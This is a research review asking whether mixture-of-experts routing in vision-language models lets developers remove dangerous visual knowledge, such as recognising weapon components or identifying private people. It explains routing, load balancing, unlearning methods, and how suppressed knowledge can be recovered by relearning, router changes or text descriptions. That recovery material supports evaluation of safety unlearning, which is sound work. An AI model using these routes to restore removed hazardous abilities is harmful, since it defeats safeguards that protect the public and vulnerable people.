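# Can category-level routing enable the targeted removal of dangerous visual knowledge?

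## What routing is, and what removing visual knowledge would mean

A mixture of experts is a neural network whose layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts. A small learned component, the router, chooses a few experts to process each input. Engineers adopted the design to save computation, because a network can have a very large number of parameters but use only a small share of them on any one image or word. The design may also be useful for safety. If a router sends most pictures of one kind of object to the same few experts, the ability to recognise that object might be located in those experts, and a developer might be able to remove the ability by deleting them.

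Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. This is hard in an ordinary "dense" network, where every parameter takes part in processing every input. The survey *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty to knowledge being spread across shared representations, so that erasing one association can disturb unrelated behaviour. Routing is attractive because it might already concentrate the chosen knowledge in particular parts of the network, which could then be removed.

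### Two abilities a developer might want to remove

A vision-language model accepts images and text and answers in text. If someone uploads a photograph of a machined metal part and asks what it is, the model might correctly identify it as a weapon component. That answer could help a buyer choose the right part from a surplus catalogue or check a home-made copy. Customs officers, bomb-disposal teams and moderators of online marketplaces need the same answer, and nothing in the photograph shows who is asking.

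Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, studied the equivalent problem for text, using 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. They concede that unlearning such knowledge may hurt defenders as much as attackers, so they propose giving the public the unlearned model and giving the original to approved users, such as security professionals and virology researchers. They prefer unlearning to training a model to refuse because attackers can get around refusals but can't extract knowledge the model lacks.

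In the other case, the model names a particular person from a photograph. A stranger who photographs a train passenger could learn their name and, from that, their address, which is a serious danger for someone hiding from a violent former partner. But a picture archivist, a reporter checking where an image came from, or a blind user sorting family photographs may have good reason to want the name. Sarwar and colleagues list a private face among the things a deployed model may have to forget.

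The targets differ in size. Weapon components form a category with many members and many pictures, while a private person is one of many identities a model can tell apart, and removing that person must leave the general ability to read faces intact. Category-level routing appears better suited to weapons, because no router has enough experts to assign one to each person.

### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

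Most current image models are transformers, which cut an image into a grid of patches and turn each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. Attention layers, in which patches exchange information, alternate with feed-forward layers, which process each patch separately. In *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021), Riquelme, Puigcerver and colleagues replaced some feed-forward layers with sets of 32 experts, each a small feed-forward network with its own weights.

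When a patch vector x reaches such a layer, the router multiplies it by a learned matrix, which yields one score per expert. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The router keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero; this is top-k selection. The output is the weighted sum that Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, wrote as

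y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x),

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is its weight. An expert with weight zero never runs, which is where the saving comes from.

Suppose a layer has four experts and k = 2. Real experts output long vectors, but suppose each of these outputs a single number, the strength of the evidence that the patch shows a weapon part.

| Expert | Router score | After softmax | Weight after top-2 | Expert's output |
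|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 10 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 6 |

Experts 1 and 2 win, and the router rescales their weights to add up to 1. The layer's output is 0.27 × 2 + 0.73 × 10, or about 7.8. (Some models skip the rescaling; *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) sets out both conventions.)

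If we delete expert 2, which carries most of the evidence, expert 4 moves into the top two. The weights become 0.73 for expert 1 and 0.27 for expert 4, and the output is about 3.1. The evidence shrinks by more than half but doesn't disappear, because expert 4, which had been idle for this patch, can also detect some of it.

Current vision-language models do this on a much larger scale. *Modality-Aware Expert Pruning for MoE-Based Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kim, 2026) reports that two open models, InternVL3.5-30B-A3B and Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, run 8 of 128 experts in each expert layer for every token (one image patch or piece of text), and that experts make up 93–94% of the models' size. InternVL has 48 such layers, so it has 6,144 experts. Image and text tokens use the same pool of experts. However, a separate vision encoder first converts every picture into tokens, and all inputs also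 share the attention layers. Deleting experts cannot remove knowledge stored in those parts.

### Load balancing

A router tends to keep choosing the same few experts unless training discourages it. Shazeer and colleagues observed that this imbalance reinforces itself, because the experts chosen more often get more training, improve faster and are then chosen even more. Developers therefore add a penalty during training, called the load-balancing loss. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives its common form as N Σ fᵢPᵢ, where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i and Pᵢ is the average softmax weight the router gives that expert. With four experts and k = 2, the penalty is 2 if the experts are used evenly (every fᵢ is 0.5 and every Pᵢ is 0.25) and 4 if the router sends every token to the same two experts with equal average weight.

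Experts can have equal average weights and still be used unequally. Riquelme and colleagues give the example of an expert that scores 0.5 on every token while two others alternate between 0.9 and 0.1. All three have the same average, but with k = 1 the router never selects the first expert. To account for this, the paper adds a term for the number of tokens each expert is likely to receive.

Balancing can work against specialisation. Training software often computes the penalty over a handful of text sequences at a time. If all of them happen to be computer code, the penalty still pushes the router to spread them over every expert. Qiu and colleagues compared this with balancing over a much larger and more varied batch. With the small batch, no expert's selection frequency passed 0.15 on code or mathematics, while with the larger one, many experts passed 0.2 on mathematics. These were language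 models, but the penalty is calculated the same way for images. Whether a model has anything like a weapons expert may therefore depend partly on the batch its developers used to compute the penalty, which they chose for other reasons.

### Routing by category

Category-level routing is a pattern in which inputs of one semantic category mostly go to the same experts or internal paths. Riquelme and colleagues give the intuition that if a model has three experts and mostly handles animals, cars and buildings, one would expect an expert for each. But they caution that experts sit at several depths of the network, that k of them act together, and that the router handles patches rather than whole images. In a photograph of a man holding a rifle, the router may send his face, the barrel and the sky behind him to different experts.

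Specialisation by modality can be mistaken for specialisation by category. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) counted which tokens each expert in Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B handles and found 462 experts for which text made up at most 5% of the load. Those experts specialise in images in general, so deleting them would damage vision as a whole. The count is no evidence that any of them handles weapons more than other objects.

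Dense networks have no router, but some of their units respond mainly to one category, such as the face-selective units in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*. *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (2019) traced a path for each class, made up of the connections that matter most for it, and found that two classes share about half their path in a small classifier called LeNet. A mixture of experts makes such paths explicit and easy to switch off.

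### Unlearning and its yardstick

An unlearning request divides the training data into a forget set, whose knowledge should be removed, and a retain set, on which performance should be preserved. The usual standard of success is a reference model retrained from scratch on the retain set alone. Sarwar and colleagues give a formal version of this standard, in which the results of unlearning must be statistically close to those of retraining: the probability of any outcome under one procedure is at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus a small allowance δ. When ε and δ are both zero, the results of the two procedures are statistically indistinguishable.

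Developers of large models can seldom afford to build this reference, and substitutes may be misleading. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes a baseline called "Retrain", but it starts from a model already trained on a large general image collection, which may have included the forgotten category.

The standard also suits the private person's case better than the weapons case. For the private person, it is close to what the law requires and the person wants, which is a model as it would have been without those pictures. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) similarly defines a request as a set of entities the model should no longer know about, while its knowledge of all others stays intact. For weapons, the standard may be too weak, because a model that never had the labelled photographs might still identify the part from diagrams and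 general engineering knowledge. It would then match the reference and remain hazardous. Li and colleagues therefore set a broader target, which is to remove a whole field of hazardous knowledge when the developer holds only samples of it.

Most methods minimise a forget loss plus a weighted retain loss. The retain loss is meant to limit collateral loss, the drop in wanted abilities that a removal causes. The main families of methods differ in how they make the model forget.

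- **Gradient ascent** runs training backwards on the forget set, adjusting the weights so that the correct answer becomes less likely. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) objects that making a model worse on some examples differs from making it behave as if it had never had them. A model that has never met a face is ordinarily unsure about it; one pushed away from the right name can be wrong in a conspicuous way.
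- **Representation misdirection (RMU)** works on the network's internal activity. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes it, RMU pushes the internal vectors for forget-set inputs towards one fixed random vector and holds those for retain-set inputs near their original values. Later layers then receive noise where they used to receive information. CUT, the related method in Li and colleagues, takes its direction from the difference between the model's activity on the prompts "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" a given subject.
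- **Edits to selected neurons or features** first locate the knowledge and then delete, dampen or retrain only that part. One variant finds the directions in the internal vectors that carry the unwanted concept and subtracts them. Sarwar and colleagues note that editing the architecture succeeds only if the developer has located the knowledge precisely. Deleting an expert belongs in this family.

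The first two families can also fail in a mixture of experts. *GRIP* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that training can lower the forget loss either by erasing the experts' knowledge or by changing the router so that the relevant questions no longer reach them. Changing the router is easier because one small matrix controls every expert in the layer. In that case, the experts keep the knowledge, and anyone who has the weights can force the router to use those experts again.

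### Suppression, removal and three claims

That outcome is suppression, in which the model stops showing the knowledge but someone can recover it with little effort. Removal means that recovering the knowledge takes about as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it. Jang and colleagues draw a similar distinction by location, where deletion clears a category out of every layer and suppression masks it only at the output. Defining removal by effort has the advantage that nobody needs to know where in the model to look. Some developers openly settle for suppression; *SoK* (2025), an overview of unlearning for language models, calls it the more pragmatic aim because full erasure is hard to guarantee. Suppression may be enough for a model that people can reach only through a company's servers, but it is much weaker protection once the weights are public.

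The case for removal by routing rests on three claims, each of which can hold while the next one fails.

1. **Shared route.** Images of the category mostly go through the same experts or paths.
2. **Storage on the route.** The knowledge needed to recognise the category lies in those experts, and not in the vision encoder, the attention layers or elsewhere.
3. **Removal by cutting.** Once those experts are gone, nothing remains from which the ability is easy to recover.

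Maps of routing are evidence only about the shared route. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) reports that deleting a unit that responded selectively to objects slightly improved performance on the task, while deleting unselective units hurt it, so evidence for the first claim can fail to support the second. Evidence for storage comes from ablation, which means switching off part of a model and seeing which abilities are lost. But a successful ablation does not establish removal. In the four-expert example, the fall in evidence from 7.8 to 3.1 could well change the model's answer and still leave plenty for further training to build on.

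Testing for removal requires a series of increasingly demanding checks. The least demanding measures how often the model still correctly names what is shown in pictures from the forget set. A low score is necessary but weak evidence of removal, because a model that refuses to answer, or one in which only the last layer has changed, also scores low.

The next test uses a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal features to find out what information they hold. Li and colleagues trained probes on half of their biology and computer-security questions, at every layer, and tested them on the other half. If a probe can pick out the weapon part from features inside a model that no longer names it, the knowledge is still there. The result should be compared with that of a probe on the retrained reference model, because any competent network has general-purpose features for metal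 and shape that allow some guessing. Jang and colleagues use a more forceful check, in which they copy the category's features from the original model into the unlearned one and see whether the right answer returns. Because part of the signal then comes from the original model, a positive result shows that the later layers can still use such features, but not whether the earlier layers still produce them.

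The most demanding test is for relearning, the return of erased knowledge after further training. The tester trains the unlearned model briefly on a few forget-set examples, or on unrelated data, and measures what comes back. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) ran this test on a language model whose score on the forget set had been reduced to 0% by several methods. Much of the knowledge returned, in most cases even when the new training data were harmless. The tester also needs to compare the result with that of a model that never had the knowledge, given the same examples and the same amount of training. If the unlearned model recognises the weapon part again after twenty photographs and the comparison model needs two thousand, the developer has suppressed the ability rather than removed it.

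## What theory predicts about isolating one category

A true weapons expert would process weapon components and very little else. Whether a network can contain one depends partly on the number of experts in a layer, which is far smaller than the number of kinds of object to recognise.

### How many categories share an expert

Suppose a model distinguishes C categories, each layer has E experts, and the router sends every image of a category to the same k of them. If the router spreads the categories evenly, each expert handles C·k/E of them. With 1,000 categories, 16 experts and k = 2, that is 125 categories per expert. With 1,024 experts and the same k, it is about 2.

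The calculation assumes that all categories are equally common, that all experts carry equal loads and that each image is routed as one unit. Real images consist of many tokens, each with its own k experts. *DecoMoE* (2026) reports that image tokens give substantial routing weight to nearly all of a 128-expert pool, usually 120 or more, while text tokens generally need 50 to 80. If each category depended on 120 of 128 experts, each expert would serve about 940 of the 1,000 categories. That figure is probably too high, since many tokens show only background. *VisMMOE* (2026) found that routing in Qwen3-VL became 32% more concentrated once some image tokens were discarded.

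Assuming equal loads may understate how much categories share experts. In *Lit Up but Not Needed*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) counted how often image tokens select each expert in Gemma-4, which has 128 experts per layer. Sixteen of them received 73% of the selections, compared with 34% in Qwen3-VL. Gemma-4's visual categories are therefore concentrated in a small part of each layer.

A category can have a unique route even if it shares every expert on that route with other categories. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) proposes splitting each expert into four smaller ones and activating four times as many for each input. Choosing 2 of 16 experts allows 120 combinations, too few to give each of 1,000 categories its own. Choosing 8 of 64 allows 4,426,165,368, but each expert still serves 125 categories because k and E have grown by the same factor. Adding layers has a similar effect. Two layers with 120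 combinations each allow 14,400 routes, but each expert still serves 125 categories.

The table shows what would happen to the other categories if a developer deleted one category's whole route through ten layers. It assumes that the router assigns routes at random and independently in each layer.

| Experts per layer | Experts used (k) | Categories per expert, of 1,000 | Other categories that lose at least one expert | Average share of another category's route lost |
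|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 125 | 94% | 12.5% |
| 64 | 8 | 125 | over 99% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 8 | 63 | over 99% | 6.3% |
| 1,024 | 2 | 2 | 4% | 0.2% |

Assuming that categories are assigned to experts at random underestimates how much removing one category would harm related ones. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* found that related object classes tend to use overlapping experts, so deleting a weapon component's route would probably harm recognition of tools more than recognition of jellyfish.

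### Rare categories and load balancing

Weapon components are also rare, and load balancing makes it hard for a rare category to fill an expert. In a balanced layer with 256 experts and k = 8, each expert handles 8/256 of the inputs, or about 3.1%. Suppose weapon components make up 0.01% of inputs. Even if they all went to one expert, they would make up only about 0.3% of its load (0.01 divided by 3.1), and the other 99.7% would be other inputs. With k = 8, the layer would need 80,000 experts before a category this rare could fill one. Images of a private person who appears in one image in ten million could make up at most 0.0003% of an expert's load in the 256-expert layer.

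Newer balancing methods let experts specialise more, but they don't remove this limit. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) describes two of them. Qwen3 uses the large-batch penalty that Qiu and colleagues tested. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-VL instead give each expert a bias, a number added to its score when the router picks the top k. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that training raises the bias of experts that have received fewer tokens than average and lowers the bias of those that have received more. Both methods still push every expert towards the same total load, which limits how well a rare category can be isolated.

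Balancing can produce experts that only look specialised. When Ge and colleagues removed the learned bias from Kimi-VL, the number of experts used almost exclusively by image tokens fell from 144 to 53, but the model's behaviour did not change.

A developer can avoid the limit by adding a weapons expert and leaving it out of the balancing calculation. That expert could then process only 0.01% of inputs. Ge and colleagues offer some indirect support. They continued training on text alone and found that text took over the image-only experts only when balancing forced the router to use them. This suggests an exempt expert could stay specialized through later training, although the experiment concerned images and text, not categories of object.

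Another option is to balance the load across devices instead of experts, so that a lightly used expert can offset a heavily used one on the same device. A developer could also show the model many more weapon images during training, but this would teach it the hazardous category more thoroughly. Some models already contain experts that don't compete for tokens, but these don't help isolate a category. *MoMoVL* (2026) describes shared experts that process every token, so they probably store general knowledge.

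An exempt expert solves only the traffic problem, because the shared attention layers and vision encoder can still learn from every weapon image. The encoder could in principle have experts too. *MoE-ViE* (2026) proposes such a design but notes that earlier attempts had not matched the best dense encoders.

### Shared parts

Many weapon components consist of tubes, springs, pins and triggers, which also occur in tools and toys. A network that has learned to detect coiled springs does not need a second detector for springs inside weapons. Much of the knowledge it needs to recognise weapon components therefore also applies to other objects. The knowledge specific to weapons may be little more than a rule for combining those features.

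*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with animals. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail; a tiger is a cat that is big and striped; a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Unlearning "tiger" perfectly leaves all of these features in place, because the definitions of cat and zebra use them. Removing "striped" as well would make the tiger harder to reconstruct but would damage the zebra. Shared features are also why a probe's result needs to be compared with the result from a retrained reference model.

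Image generators, which produce pictures from text, provide a way to put numbers on this trade-off. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, treat each concept as a region in the space of the network's internal activity. They define κ as the fraction of the target's region that other concepts also occupy. Suppose that after erasure no prompt produces the target with a probability above ε. Their theorem then puts a lower limit on γ, the average shift in internal activity for the other concepts:

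γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L,

where L is the most that one unit of shift can change the probability of producing a concept. If erasure is complete (ε = 0), γ can be zero only when there is no overlap at all.

The theorem assumes that erasure must move all of the target's activity by some minimum distance. It also needs a regularity condition to infer harm across the other concepts from overlap in the target's region, since a target could overlap heavily with two neighbours and not at all with thousands of others. The experiments nonetheless fit the formula well. Under an aggressive method called STEREO, erasing "castle" (κ about 0.27) shifted the activity of neighbouring concepts by 75.9 units on average, and erasing "dog" (κ about 0.89) shifted it by 257.0. The shift was 3.4 times as large for "dog", and κ was 3.3 times as large. None of the thirteen methods tested suppressed, on average, more than 90%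 of direct requests for the target while preserving more than 80% of the model's ability to draw its neighbours.

Wang and colleagues did not test hazardous concepts, and κ for a weapon component is hard to guess. It was 0.83 for cars and 0.37 for snakes, while for castles it was 0.27 in one generator and 0.72 in another. A developer would have to measure κ in the specific model they want to change, which is possible before any unlearning begins. If the theorem also applies to recognising images, not just generating them, routing would help to the extent that it lowers the overlap.

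### Superposition

Even a feature that only weapons have may lack a neuron of its own. Networks often pack many unrelated concepts into one neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern of activity across several neurons and letting the patterns overlap. Overlapping patterns interfere when their features occur together. This seldom happens with rare features, so they are more likely to overlap, as the essay *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* points out. Weapon components are rare in ordinary image collections, so their features may overlap with others in this way.

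*The Story So Far*, an explainer on interpretability research, gives a three-neuron code in which neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat" (1, 1, 0), 1 and 3 mean "chair" (1, 0, 1), and 2 and 3 mean "bread" (0, 1, 1). Switching off neurons 1 and 2 to remove "cat" would also turn both "chair" and "bread" into (0, 0, 1), so the network could no longer tell them apart.

Subtracting the "cat" pattern does less damage than deleting neurons. It turns "chair" into (0.5, −0.5, 1) and "bread" into (−0.5, 0.5, 1), which remain distinguishable, though each loses a quarter of its original signal. Deleting an expert is much less selective than deleting two neurons, because it removes every pattern stored in thousands of weights.

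Researchers disagree about how much real networks rely on superposition. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with its ordinary neurons as with the features extracted by sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks built to untangle overlapping patterns. If that holds for vision, a developer may be able to remove knowledge cleanly by deleting individual neurons. It would still be a weak reason to delete whole experts, because an expert can serve 125 categories even if each of its neurons has a single purpose.

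### Recognition by description

Some vision-language models can pick out an object without having learned its name. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, which uses one network to turn images into vectors and another to do the same for text. Training used 400 million image-caption pairs. For each batch of N pairs, it made the vectors of the N true pairs more similar and those of the N² − N false pairs less similar.

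To classify a picture, a user writes a text for each possible answer, and CLIP chooses the text whose vector is closest to the picture's. These texts can be names or descriptions, so CLIP has no fixed list of categories. If unlearning has broken the link between a weapon part and its name, a user could instead describe the part's shape, material and markings, perhaps by copying from a parts manual.

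Tests that use names would miss this. *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient* (2024) reports that removing classes including "revolver" and "rifle" from CLIP could reduce accuracy on a forgotten class to 0%, while changing accuracy on the other classes by at most about two percentage points. The test measured whether CLIP matched the pictures with class names, so it doesn't show whether a description would still have worked.

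In practice, CLIP handles descriptions badly. *Real Classification by Description* (Baron, Tankel and colleagues, 2024) replaced class names with descriptions written by a language model. For a large version of CLIP, accuracy fell from 78.7% to 65.0% on 101 dishes and from 72.1% to 12.1% on 196 car models. The car result is well above chance but too low to be of much use for identifying a part. Cars are probably a better guide to weapon components than dishes are, since both cars and weapon components are manufactured objects that differ in small details. On a broader set of objects, *Investigating the Role of Attribute Context in Vision-Language Models for Object Recognition* (2023) found that removing class names lowered accuracy by up to 40.5 percentage points.

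This weakness seems to belong to CLIP more than to vision-language models in general. Baron and colleagues also tested models on choosing the right colour, shape or size for parts of birds from six options. CLIP averaged 23% on shape, not far above the 17% expected from guessing, while GPT-4-vision, which answers in text and is now several generations old, averaged 81%. A model that can recognise individual parts that well, and can reason about text, has most of the abilities needed to match a photograph with a page from a manual.

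Shumailov and colleagues argue that no unlearning method can stop a language model from using a concept that the user supplies in the prompt, even if the model never trained on it. They conclude that developers also need to filter what users ask and what the model answers. To supply a description, though, the user needs a good idea of what the object might be. Someone holding an unknown piece of metal would have to give the model a set of candidate descriptions, whereas the original model would have named it.

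Labelled photographs could also be used to recover a removed category. Radford and colleagues found that on ImageNet, a standard collection of object photographs, giving CLIP the class names worked about as well as training a simple classifier on CLIP's features with 16 labelled images per class. Across their datasets, the median number needed to match the class names was 5.4 images per class. If unlearning removes a category's name but leaves the features, a handful of labelled photographs may be enough to replace the name.

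### The case for isolation

These arguments describe ordinary models, whose developers never tried to make a category removable, but some specialisation arises even in those models. *Harnessing Domain Specialists* found experts that respond mainly to medical, mathematical or satellite images, and training only the experts selected for a domain matched or beat training the full model. However, the selected experts and the other parts trained with them made up 21.7% to 47.0% of the model's parameters, far more than a developer would want to delete to remove one kind of object.

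Sparse routing may also reduce superposition. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, found that features tend to be represented more separately when a model uses a smaller share of its experts at a time. With suitable starting weights, experts came to specialise in coherent combinations of features. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models. A probe reading one neuron inside an expert could often detect a concept almost perfectly, while a probe reading one neuron in a dense model did much worse. If weapon components are represented like the concepts in that study, a developer could use routing to find the right expert and then remove only a few neurons within it.

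Training can push further in this direction. A text-only method called EMO changes pretraining so that experts divide up by domain, and an exempt expert removes the limit set by rarity. Having more experts also helps, as the last row of the table shows. Moreover, a category can share an expert without depending on it. When Ge and colleagues removed all 727 of Qwen3-VL's image-only experts at once, average accuracy fell by less than one percentage point because other experts could do the same work. Deleting a weapons expert might therefore cause little collateral loss, but the same redundancy could preserve the weapons ability.

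The most practical argument for removal is that it can be useful even when imperfect. If recovering the ability takes several hundred labelled photographs and some skill in training models, most people who would have typed a question into the original model will give up. How much this helps depends on whether each person has to do that work themselves. Once a model's weights are public, one capable person can restore its knowledge of weapon components and publish the result. But restoring the ability to name one private person is useful only to the few people looking for them, and each of them would probably have to do the work alone.

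## What maps of routing show in vision models

A map of routing records which experts process which images. It is easy to make, because anyone running the model can log the router's choices, and it shows directly whether images of a category share a route. Researchers have found patterns this way in both small image classifiers and large vision-language models, but most of the image groups they found are far broader than a category like "weapon component".

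### Heatmaps of classes and experts

Riquelme and colleagues made the first such maps of a large vision model in 2021. They trained the model on about 305 million labelled images, fine-tuned it on ImageNet and then ran ImageNet images through it. For each expert and each of the 1,000 classes, they averaged the router's weight for that expert over all patches of all images in the class. For each layer, this gives a grid with 32 expert columns and 1,000 class rows. A bright cell marks an expert that a class uses heavily.

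In the last few layers, each expert had high weights for a small set of classes. In the early layers, the choice of expert depended instead on the patch's position in the image, perhaps because patches from the same position, such as a corner, tend to look alike.

Routing also mattered most in the late layers. In a related model, the same team replaced one trained router at a time with one that picked experts at random. This did little harm in most of the earlier layers, but the model depended heavily on the routers in the last two. This is encouraging for removal because the layers that sort images by class are also the ones where routing most affects the answer.

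However, the grids make routes look tidier than they are. Averaging over a class hides how individual pictures are routed, and most pictures used most of the experts in every layer across all their patches. The researchers also reordered the classes separately for each layer, which can make unrelated classes look like a solid block.

The grids also weight every class equally, however rare it is in use. An expert can therefore look like a weapons expert on the grid even if weapons, being rare, make up a tiny share of the inputs it processes.

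Videau, Leite and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Experts for Image Classification*, mapped routing with the classes in ImageNet's order, which groups related classes together (numbers 151 to 268 are all dog breeds). In a small transformer with eight experts per layer, the first three expert layers routed all classes in much the same way. In the last three, some experts tended to receive animals and others objects. In networks with more experts, classes still tended to go to particular experts, but the classes sent to any one expert were often scattered across the list. Videau and colleagues concluded that vision models of this kind have no coherent division of labour and gain accuracy from extra capacity instead.

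The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. An expert that handles thirty unrelated classes would look specialised in a reordered grid and scattered in one that keeps related classes together. Training scale could also matter, since Riquelme and colleagues used far more images.

In the later study, the transformer used an average of seven of the eight experts per picture. A convolutional network, which processes small neighbourhoods of pixels and combines the results, used an average of 10.5 experts when it had 16 and 15.8 when it had 32. Most experts processed less than a tenth of the picture about half the time, often in patches that did not touch. Some experts in the convolutional network mostly processed the borders of images and others the centre, whatever the images showed. A developer who deleted every expert used for a picture of a weapon part would therefore delete about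 half of a 32-expert layer.

### Grouping by visual form

Classes with unrelated names may still share a shape or texture. In *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025) looked for such groupings in 350,000 hand-drawn sketches of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils. Their network compressed each sketch into 32 numbers. A router then chose one expert to redraw the sketch from those numbers, and training rewarded accurate redrawing.

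In one version, the researchers used the class labels to assign each sketch to one of five experts. In the other, the router made the assignments itself. The second version made smaller errors (15.7 at its best, with about seven experts, against 16.6 for the version using labels). Its assignments correlated strongly with the labels, at 0.80, but differed when a drawing looked more like another category. For example, a cat drawn as a round face with whiskers could go to the expert for faces.

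With 23 active experts, the router divided the classes further by form. Horizontal pencils, vertical pencils and pencils at other angles went to different experts. A probe predicted a sketch's expert from the 32 numbers with 93.4% accuracy but its class with only 85.1%, so the router's groups were easier to tell apart than the human-defined classes.

The same study helps explain why. A single expert trained on one class made much smaller errors than one trained on the same number of mixed sketches (18.4 against 24.0). An expert benefits from inputs that resemble each other, whether or not people give them the same label.

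Redrawing a sketch depends more on angle and outline than naming an object does, so a classifier's router might be less sensitive to them. The result still suggests a practical problem for removal. A rifle bolt looks like a rod from the side and a ring from the end. If a router separates those views, images of rifle bolts take at least two routes, and each route may also process images of harmless rods or rings.

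### What the experts respond to

Routing shows what an expert receives, which may differ from what it responds to. *Beyond Routing* (Tangtartharakul and Storrs, 2026) measured both. Each network passes an image through three shared blocks of layers, then a router sends the whole image, not separate patches, to two of the network's 4, 8 or 16 experts. All the networks have about 46 million parameters in total, so those with more experts have smaller experts.

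The networks were trained on 100,000 photographs without category labels from the STL10 collection. Their task was to produce similar vectors for two altered copies of the same photograph and different vectors for different photographs. Ten networks of each size were trained from different random starting points to find out which patterns were accidents of training.

The STL10 test images have ten labelled classes, all animals or vehicles. Most experts received mainly animate or mainly inanimate things from these images. The images with the highest routing scores for an expert often came from one class, so someone looking only at the routing might conclude that the network had experts for trucks, birds or planes.

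Tangtartharakul and Storrs then bypassed the router. They sent every image through every expert and used the length of each expert's output vector to measure how strongly it responded. One expert responded most strongly to deer. They then tested it on THINGS, a collection of 26,107 photographs covering 1,854 kinds of object. On this wider range, the same expert responded most strongly to grainy, finely textured images, and the deer photographs had been the grainy ones in the first test. Deleting this expert to remove knowledge of deer would therefore have removed a texture detector.

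Tangtartharakul and Storrs also used THINGS to measure the gap between routing and response. An earlier project asked people about 4.7 million times to pick the odd one out of three objects, and derived 66 dimensions from their answers, such as "animal-related" and "metallic/artificial". Tangtartharakul and Storrs used these dimensions to predict each expert's routing score and response strength for one image of each of the 1,854 objects. The table gives the results for a four-expert network as r², the share of the variation that the dimensions predict, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

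| Expert | r² for routing | Strongest dimension in routing | r² for response | Strongest dimension in response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | house and furnishing | 0.14 | electronics and technology |
| 1 | 0.53 | animal-related | 0.13 | fine-grained pattern |
| 2 | 0.54 | house and furnishing | 0.20 | transport and movement |
| 3 | 0.42 | animal-related | 0.14 | animal-related |

Human dimensions predict about half of the variation in routing but at most a fifth of the variation in response. Expert 3 is the only expert whose strongest dimension is the same for both. The low figures for response show that a label based on routing can describe an expert poorly. They don't prove that experts ignore categories, because the measure of response is the length of a vector, a single number that leaves out most of what the vector represents.

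One division between experts was very stable across networks. For all ten networks of a given size, Tangtartharakul and Storrs calculated how differently each expert represented each pair of the 1,854 objects. They then grouped experts with similar sets of differences, trying every number of groups from 2 to 15. Two groups fitted best in the four-expert networks. One responded to animate, organic and irregularly textured things, and the other mainly to artificial and geometric ones. The same split dominated in networks with 8 and 16 experts. The researchers suggest that it recurs because it is the largest source of variation in natural images.

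Routing was less consistent in networks with more experts. The researchers checked how often two altered copies of the same photograph, differing in crop, colour or blur, went to the same pair of experts. This happened 79% of the time with four experts, 58% with eight and 45% with sixteen. Chance would give 17%, 4% and under 1%, so the routing was far from random. An exact match is also harder to achieve when there are more possible pairs, and sharing only one of the two experts counts as a mismatch. Even so, in the largest networks a change of crop or colour usually altered a photograph's route.

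These networks were small, and the researchers caution that experts with more capacity, in large commercial models, may behave differently.

### Routing in vision-language models

In large vision-language models, the sharpest division is between experts that mostly process image tokens and those that mostly process text. Ge and colleagues counted an expert as image-only if it received more than an even share of image tokens and that share was over ten times its share of text tokens. In Qwen3-VL, the 727 image-only experts received 24.8% of the expert selections made for image tokens and 0.6% of those made for text tokens.

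Such counts depend on the mix of inputs. Image tokens outnumbered text tokens 18 to 1 in the test data, and without a correction for this imbalance, 60% of Qwen3-VL's experts would have fallen in the group that text seldom uses. A developer mapping a rare category would need to make the same correction.

The image-only experts do not seem to respond to particular objects. Ge and colleagues gave the models ASCII art, pictures made of typed characters, as ordinary text. The models routed it to these experts far more often than captions. Shuffling the characters within each line made the pictures unrecognisable but left the routing unchanged, which suggests that the experts were not responding to the depicted shapes. In photographs, the experts received patches showing the object in question at 2.7 times the rate expected from even routing, and background patches at 2.3 times.

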